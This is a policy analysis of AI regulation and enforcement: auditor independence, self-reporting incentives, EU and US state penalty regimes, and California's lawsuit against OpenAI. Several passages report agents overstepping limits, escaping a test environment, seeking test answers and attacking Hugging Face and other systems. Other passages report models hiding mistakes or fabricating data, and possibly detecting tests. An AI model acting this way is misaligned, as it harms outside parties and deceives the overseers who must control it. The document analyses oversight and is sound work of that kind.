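- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

In the control group, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers to satisfy the regulator. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both groups also reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

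Average pollution from factories in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This evidence is unusually strong because few studies of corporate misconduct assign companies at random, and even fewer measure the harm itself instead of counting violations.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. It also doesn't show that more checking always works. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same team reported that doubling the rate of government inspections in Gujarat improved compliance only slightly. The extra inspections went to randomly chosen factories and found fewer extreme violators than inspectors found when they chose the factories themselves.

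AI audits could copy much of the Gujarat design. Developers could pay into a fund, a public body could choose the auditor and set the fee, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. American financial auditing already works partly this way. Companies still pay their auditors, but since the Enron scandal the auditors' work has been inspected by a public board, which can punish them for doing it badly.

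Assigning auditors at random would be harder with AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and few people who can audit them, many of whom used to work for one or hope to. Repeat measurements are also less conclusive than they are with smoke, since a model may behave differently on a second run or detect that it is being tested. These are reasons to spend more on repeat tests, but it would still be unwise to let the developer choose the tester.

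An AI auditor also needs to be able to choose what to investigate. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the July intrusion only because OpenAI let them in, and on terms that OpenAI set. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings still embarrassed OpenAI, so the exercise was not a whitewash. But an honest auditor will learn a lot about the agents and very little about any misconduct by the people in charge of them if it may not ask what the company knew and when.

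### Investigators who can demand documents

A state attorney general can demand internal messages and logs, question people under oath and ask a court to punish a company that refuses. California's attorney general used this power when he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Members of Congress also asked the company for records, with little success. A member's letter has no legal force unless a committee backs it with a subpoena. In the EU, the European Commission can now demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

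Investigators have difficulty knowing what to ask for. A frontier developer's agents may produce more text in a day than a team of lawyers could read in a year, and a company can easily answer a vague demand with a vague reply. A subpoena may yield little at first, as when California complained that OpenAI had responded with blog posts. An employee who can name the right meeting, or an audit that identifies the right week, can make the demand much harder to evade. Investigators also usually begin after the harm has occurred, because they need some reason to start.

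They also need the records to exist. SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years, but it has no similar requirement for logs of agents in testing. Keeping those logs for a few years would cost little compared with the computing power that produced them. Such a requirement would be most useful if developers stored copies where the agents couldn't edit them.

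### Does punishment make companies hide problems?

In every channel described so far, a developer's own records can be used against it, which gives it a reason to keep fewer of them. Suppose a serious violation carries a $2 billion penalty whether or not the developer reports it, and a developer that discovers one and stays silent has a 10% chance of being exposed. Silence then costs $200 million on average, while reporting costs $2 billion, so the developer has a strong financial incentive not to report.

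In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed charging violators who report themselves slightly less than they could expect to pay if they stayed silent. In the earlier example, a penalty of $190 million would make reporting cheaper for the developer than silence. It would still deter the violation, because it is more than the $100 million the developer saved by skipping a safeguard.

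But a developer can also avoid finding out about misconduct. If it doesn't monitor its models, there may be no record for anyone to discover, and its chance of exposure might be only 4%. Its expected penalty is then $80 million. To make monitoring worthwhile, the authority would have to set the penalty for self-reported misconduct below $80 million, which would make skipping the safeguard profitable. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) identified the underlying problem: a company that polices itself can increase its own expected penalty. The most direct remedy is to require monitoring and punish developers that don't do it, which an inspector can check without waiting for an incident. This is the best argument for the monitoring that OpenAI asked California to require, whatever the company's motives.

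Aviation has the longest experience with encouraging people to report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

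The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and identifying details before sharing what they learn. The FAA promised not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the agency learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the penalty when the pilot:

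- reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it,
- acted inadvertently,
- committed no crime, had no accident and showed no lack of qualification,
- had no violation on record in the previous five years.

NASA has since received more than two million reports. Pilots and others in aviation evidently trust the system, and its warnings have led to fixes to confusing charts, procedures and equipment. It's hard to say how many lives it has saved, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a mistake is.

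There is some evidence that companies respond to similar offers. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that discover, disclose and correct their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. A safe harbour for AI developers would therefore achieve little if they expected nobody to catch them.

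A safe harbour can protect prompt reporting while leaving the underlying misconduct open to punishment. This answers the usual objection that safe harbours let wrongdoers escape punishment just by filing a report. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, and under such a rule it could have reported this immediately without being penalised for the report. If it had then carried on testing in the same flawed environment, the state could still have punished it for recklessness in July, and Hugging Face could still have sued.

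This reply is right about deliberate or reckless conduct, but it doesn't remove the incentive to stay silent. Investigators can use a report to decide where to look, even if they may not quote it in court. Aviation rules avoid this problem by barring the FAA from using the reports at all. The FAA loses little because radar, air traffic controllers and other crews supply independent evidence. AI regulators often have no other evidence, so the same bar could make it impossible to punish a reckless developer. It is therefore safer to offer companies that report misconduct a reduced penalty, of the kind Kaplow and Shavell describe, than immunity, and to keep the full penalty for those that conceal it.

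Individual engineers are in a position more like the pilots'. They could report to a body with no power to punish anyone, and receive full protection for honest mistakes. Anonymity would be harder to guarantee than in aviation, because removing the company's name from a report hides very little when only half a dozen companies could have written it. The body might have to delay its warnings or combine several incidents into one warning, and either would make them less useful to other developers.

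## What penalties can regulators impose on AI developers?

The penalties a regulator can impose for misconduct depend on the law it enforces. Four laws target developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that chapter since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

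| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations, but penalties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Violations | Breaching the Act's duties, refusing information or access, giving misleading answers, ignoring an order | Missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own safety framework | Same as California | Same as California, plus skipping the yearly audit |
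| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Information requests to more than 30 companies, no fine announced | No penalty announced | Not yet in force | Not yet in force, and audits start in 2028 |

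### What the European Commission can do

The EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules apply wherever the developer is headquartered (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

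Four articles of the Act give the Commission its powers. It can demand documents and information (Article 91). It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access (Article 92). It can order a developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it (Article 93). It can also fine developers (Article 101).

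Cornelißen (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026) notes that an order under Article 93 normally follows a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This is fairly close to the ladder of sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Cornelißen also notes that the Commission can fine a developer for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. A company would risk a fine just for answering the Commission the way California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas.

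A regulation in force since 10 August lets companies see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Under the EU treaties, an appeal suspends a Commission decision only if the court orders it. This avoids a weakness of Ireland's data protection fines, which are not payable until a court confirms them.

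### The first information requests

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the new powers, and the AI Office soon used the mildest of them, requesting information. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the first requests to 1 September. They actually went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU.

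Reports from that week support the earlier date. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and a spokesman told MLex that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The later date probably comes from a second round of news stories, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which appeared on 1 September.

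The August requests may not have gone mainly to the companies behind the summer's incidents. Cornelißen reports that most went to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. Both had received requests by mid-October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, explains that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. The Office asked about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

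Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, but OpenAI was testing experimental models when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Commission could argue that a failure in testing is evidence of how OpenAI manages the risks of the models it sells. No court has ruled on this.

The AI Office also has few people for the job. Shortly before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, little more than one for each company that received a request (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In October, the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

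On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable. A recall would hurt European businesses that have built products on the model, so the Commission also faces the commitment problem. A temporary restriction on a new release would be easier to carry out and is therefore a more believable threat.

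### What the states can do

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty for large developers of $1 million per violation, "dependent upon the severity of the violation", and only the attorney general can sue for it (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

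The law also does not specify how to count violations. If a company promises four risk assessments for every model and skips them all for three models, the state could count one violation, three or twelve, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, $3 million or $12 million. In New York or Illinois, twelve violations could cost up to $34 million if a court agreed to treat eleven of them as repeats.

New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file, but this rule is closer to a registration fee than to a licence that a regulator can revoke. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, requires little more in the statement than names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer without a statement faces a penalty of $1,000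 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. The company may not tie the auditor's fee to the result, but it still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped a similar requirement from its bill after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. Another difference is that the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, pays penalties into an attorney general's fund. This gives the enforcer some stake in winning, but a long case against a frontier developer could easily cost more than the $1 million it might bring in.

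Earlier versions of the California and New York laws had larger penalties. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 records a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a tenfold cut in New York, from maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied the maximum penalty to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the computing power cost $1 billion, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million. A limit set this way rises as developers spend more on training, while a fixed sum matters less as the companies grow.

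None of the three laws gives a state the power to withdraw a model. They leave other state laws intact, and California is relying on broader powers to seek court orders as well as money in its suit against OpenAI. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations of their AI laws, as Wilson Sonsini notes.

### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. At that rate, about $128,000 a minute, it would take in enough to pay California's maximum penalty in eight minutes and New York's maximum for a repeat violation in 23.

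The EU's percentage makes an enormous difference. Four quarters like that one would bring in $68 billion, and 3% of this is about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue. (For any company with turnover below €500 million, 3% comes to less than €15 million, so the fixed sum applies instead.)

But the EU bases its percentage on turnover in the previous financial year, which greatly lowers the maximum fine for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If its revenue had been the same in every quarter of 2025, the most the Commission could fine it in 2026 would be about $170 million, a twelfth of the figure above.

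These sums can go straight into Becker's condition, that a penalty deters when its size multiplied by its probability exceeds what the company saves. Take the earlier example of a safeguard that costs $100 million:

| Maximum fine | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Cannot deter, even if certain |
| $170 million | More than 59% |
| $2 billion | More than 5% |

If skipping the safeguard also avoids a delay, bringing the total saving to $500 million, the $2 billion fine needs a 25% chance of being imposed to deter, and the $170 million fine would not deter even if it were certain. To reach $100 million in penalties under SB 53, the attorney general would have to prove a hundred violations and get the maximum for each.

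A $1 million fine is still large enough to deter some violations. Publishing a transparency report on time takes a developer a few days of staff work, so even a modest chance of a $1 million fine outweighs the saving from publishing late. An official finding that a company broke a safety law may also drive away customers, and it could help people who later sue. But it is a mistake to apply the same maximum to a late report and a missing safeguard, because a developer can save thousands of times more by omitting the safeguard.

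### When a company's own framework becomes law

SB 53 makes previously voluntary safety frameworks a legal requirement for large developers. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it protects model weights. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but it breaks the law if it violates its own framework or lies about following it.

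AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sensibly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A legislature that set detailed test thresholds in 2025 would have designed them for models that are now obsolete.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. In February it complained about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

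OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI conceded its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

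OpenAI published its interpretation of a legally binding rule together with the model, when the stricter reading would have delayed the launch. Its staff may have intended that interpretation all along, but the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any doubt beforehand, which seems right whichever reading is correct.

The September complaint was about a newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with SB 53. It commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project found no tiers in what OpenAI published about the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra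 in September.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that framework has no category for loss of control, a danger that the Hugging Face attack had just brought to wide attention.

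The September case looks stronger than the February one because anyone can check whether a published document contains a tier. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but that would be a poor defence because SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish a summary of the assessments they make under their framework, including the results, by the time they deploy a new model.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation in February, and no penalty under SB 53 has followed either complaint so far.

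### The reward for being vague

SB 53 makes it safer for a company to publish a vague framework, which tells outsiders less, than a precise one. Suppose two companies each release a model without assessing the risk of losing control of it. One had promised to publish a tier from one to three for that risk before every release, so a prosecutor needs only the published documents to show that it broke its framework. The other had promised to "consider severe risks and respond appropriately". It can answer that it considered the risk and judged no response appropriate, so its expected penalty is close to zero.

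Loose wording in OpenAI's older framework gave the company a defence in a dispute in February, but its newer framework was clear enough to give critics a case in September. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are". Lawyers at other companies have presumably noticed that loosely worded rules are easier to defend against.

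A company can also change the rules in its own framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The text is unclear about whether a company could change a rule, release a model under the new one and tell the public weeks later.

A $1 million fine probably has little influence on how companies write their frameworks today, and fear of embarrassment may matter more. But a larger fine would give companies more reason to write vague frameworks unless legislators also set a minimum standard. Illinois's audits will have a similar effect because they check a company against its own framework. They will catch more broken promises, which will give companies a reason to make fewer promises.

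New York's law is a little better because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and the state's new oversight office can write rules to implement this requirement. The EU's approach is more complete because the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks, even if their frameworks are vague.

### Competing bills in Congress

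Several proposals would create federal rules, but Congress has passed none of them. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Mills reports that the bill would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

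A daily penalty suits a continuing violation. At $250,000 a day, the fine for a single violation would reach California's maximum on the fourth day and $91 million after a year, so a company could no longer gain by delaying a repair. The penalty works badly for a violation that ends within a day, because the fine could not exceed $250,000, which is a quarter of California's maximum and about two minutes of revenue for Anthropic. The board's power to set standards may matter more than the fine, since companies would no longer write the rules that bind them.

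Anthropic drafted its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

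That test would be very hard to meet in time. The day before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no official could have proved to a judge that anything was imminent, because only OpenAI had the evidence. In the EU, the Commission can restrict a model by its own order, and a developer that disagrees must challenge the order in court. Requiring a court hearing first does protect companies from officials who want to punish them for political reasons, which Anthropic has had cause to worry about since its dispute with the Defense Department. A compromise would be to let the government suspend a release for a few weeks on its own authority and require a judge's approval for a longer suspension.

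### Should federal law override the states?

Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June, is broader. Mills reports that it would override state laws on AI development for three years but leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

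The usual argument for overriding state law is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. The argument is weak so far for frontier safety, because the three state laws on it share their main definitions, thresholds and lists of violations. States passed 131 AI laws in 2024, but most of them concerned specific uses such as deepfakes and hiring. The House draft would override the frontier safety laws, which are the most uniform, and leave most of the other state AI laws in place.

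It would also be hard to apply. SB 53 covers frameworks, internal use and public releases together, so courts would have to decide which of its duties concern development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and testing surely counts as development. The states could therefore lose their power over such incidents for three years, even if Congress put nothing in its place.

California's law doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a federal agency could displace part of it without a new act of Congress.

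Under their AI laws, California and New York can let a developer report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The engrossed text of the Illinois bill extends this option to all of the law's requirements, if the federal rules also require independent audits. Congress could take the same approach by overriding state duties only where an equivalent federal duty, with a penalty attached, is already in force.

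## What has happened when AI companies were accused of misconduct?

No authority has yet announced a penalty under a law written for frontier AI. The most important case against a developer, California's suit against OpenAI, rests on two laws much older than the industry. The suit arose from the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI didn't have to report under SB 53 because, in the state's view, the harm fell below that law's threshold.

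### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from attempting dangerous attacks. The agents escaped the test environment and looked for the answers to the test. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 hostile actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California alleges that around 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack.

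OpenAI learned of the attack from its victim, which had also reported it to the FBI, and announced it publicly on 21 July.

California alleges there had been plenty of warning. EconoTimes lists two earlier episodes from the complaint, in May and June. Agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and made roughly 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki. OpenAI agrees there were "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It says it regarded the wiki episode as similar to problems it had already disclosed.

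The two sides therefore disagree more about what OpenAI should have concluded from the agents' actions than about the actions themselves. If staff knew in June that agents were reaching the internet, it is hard to see why they ran a hacking test in July without first confirming that the agents were contained. If staff had not yet connected the episodes, the state can still argue that competent monitoring would have revealed the connection.

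### From a letter to a lawsuit

Relying on press reports, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They demanded that OpenAI preserve eleven categories of records, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activities, and stop testing its models on advanced attacks until it could do so safely.

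A letter like this can't compel anyone to answer, but its demand for records had some force because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. That partly makes up for SB 53 not requiring companies to keep the logs of agents in testing. The demand to stop testing was less wise. Developers use these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous enough to need restrictions, so it would be better to insist on a secure test environment than to end the tests.

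California did not sign. All fifteen signatories were Republicans, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, so OpenAI can't easily dismiss the pressure as partisan.

OpenAI slowed down somewhat before any court was involved. It paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. In August, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that it was "a good time to slow down", in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

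Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed six cases that month of models hiding mistakes or making up data, and explained how it would report such incidents in future. On 25 September OpenAI announced another pause, this time in training its most capable models. Bonta served his subpoena on 30 September, and the pause ended the next day. The state says OpenAI then "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena, and it sued on 16 November.

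Four months from an attack to a lawsuit is fast. By comparison, the same office settled with a mortgage company in June 2026 over its conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic (California Attorney General, *Consumer Protection*, 2026). But a lawsuit only starts a process that could easily take years.

### The two legal claims

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived. The California Attorney General argues in a complaint that OpenAI assured people it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its own Preparedness Framework.

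This claim can turn a voluntary promise into a legal risk. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework before any law required one, and can rewrite it. But if customers and the public relied on a description of safeguards that didn't exist, the state can sue over the description. As with SB 53, a company can reduce this risk by keeping its promises or by making vaguer ones.

The other claim is public nuisance, a doctrine that courts developed for things like blocked roads and polluted rivers, which harm a whole community. The state argues that anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet is at risk from the next escape, and shouldn't have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, says this appears to be the first time an American state has used nuisance law against the behaviour of AI agents in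 internal testing. (Florida's suit in June also pleaded public nuisance, but over ChatGPT.)

Nuisance law fits this kind of danger because the state can sue without identifying a victim who lost money, but it is uncertain how far judges will extend it. In a California case over lead paint, a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion towards removing the danger from people's homes. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it found that the doctrine did not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI might also argue that an attack that ended in July leaves no nuisance for a judge to remove.

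The state answers that argument with the number of incidents. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. Mills describes all 80 as undisclosed, but OpenAI had made some of them public, including the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges break-ins at foreign government databases of health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

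This count is hard to interpret because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a health database could both qualify as a loss of control. OpenAI could clarify the count by describing each incident, but the state says the company has refused to.

### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said California's suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

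The complaint about being singled out has some merit. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. If California punishes only the company whose victim noticed, the others may try to avoid detection.

It is weaker as a legal defence. In a famous American case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The reply also does not answer the deception claim, since other labs' trouble with their agents has no bearing on whether OpenAI described its own testing honestly.

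No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

### How many violations?

California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and it has named two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The statute doesn't say what counts as one violation, so the total depends almost entirely on how the judge counts:

| One violation is | Number | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
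| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| A hostile action in Hugging Face's logs | 17,600 | $88 million |
| A misled user, supposing there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

Only the last of these would exceed the $100 million saved by skipping the safeguard in the earlier example, even if OpenAI were certain to pay.

There is precedent for large penalties. In 2020 a California judge found that Johnson & Johnson had misled people about its pelvic mesh implants, and counted about 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. Most of these were brochures and other marketing. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, or $344 million in total, which an appeals court later reduced to about $302 million. But $2,500 per violation is a maximum, and the judge has to consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was and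 what the defendant can afford.

California therefore has more to gain from proving deception than from proving loss of control, because violations for a deceptive statement can be counted by the number of people it reached. But deception may also be harder to prove. Johnson & Johnson's brochures were aimed at doctors and patients deciding about surgery, but very few ChatGPT users have read the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI will surely say that its promises about test environments misled hardly anyone.

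### What a judge could order

The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, and it wants court orders to end them. The orders may matter more than the money because they could delay OpenAI's work. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost $400 million, a thousand times the lowest penalty in the table.

A judge could, for instance, bar OpenAI from running hacking tests until an outside expert had checked that the environment was secure. The order could also require continuous monitoring of agents during tests, logs that the agents can't edit, and prompt notice to anyone whose systems an agent enters. Such an order would be easier to impose than a ban because OpenAI could keep selling its existing products, and the people who depend on ChatGPT would barely notice.

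OpenAI has already taken some of these steps voluntarily. It chose its four evaluators and decided when to start and stop its September pause, which lasted less than a week. But under a court order, it would need the court's permission to stop early. If it broke the order, it could face a penalty of up to $6,000 a day under the Unfair Competition Law, which is trivial for OpenAI, but the judge could also hold the company in contempt and impose stricter terms.

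The weak point is expertise, because a judge in San Francisco cannot tell whether a test environment is secure and will have to rely on a monitor. The California Attorney General's investigators say OpenAI has refused to give them details of the full set of incidents. If the parties settle early, OpenAI will know far more than the state about which terms would constrain it.

### What OpenAI promised California in 2025

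California had an earlier chance to set terms because a charity controlled OpenAI. When the company wanted to reorganise its for-profit business in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the plan. California Attorney General Bonta's office investigated for a year and a half. In October 2025, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions to ensure that charitable assets served their purpose, that "safety will be prioritized" and that OpenAI would stay in California.

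Under the more concrete terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, and its safety committee kept the power to halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the directors of the for-profit company were to consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

These undertakings give California some extra leverage. OpenAI made them directly to the official who is now suing it, so it would struggle to dismiss them as aspirations. The state also claims that OpenAI's culture puts growth before safety, which, if true, would be hard to reconcile with what OpenAI promised. Bonta's power to supervise charities doesn't depend on a signed agreement, so he has a continuing interest in how the Foundation behaves.

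But the undertakings are weaker than they look. A promise to "prioritise" safety is nearly impossible to breach in a way a court could recognise. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. The two claims in the November suit also rest on other laws. Bonta could threaten to reopen the restructuring, as the Economic Security Project's coalition asked in May, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. But investors have since put money into the new company, and unwinding the deal would hurt many people who had no part in the July attack, so OpenAI has reason to doubt that he would do it.

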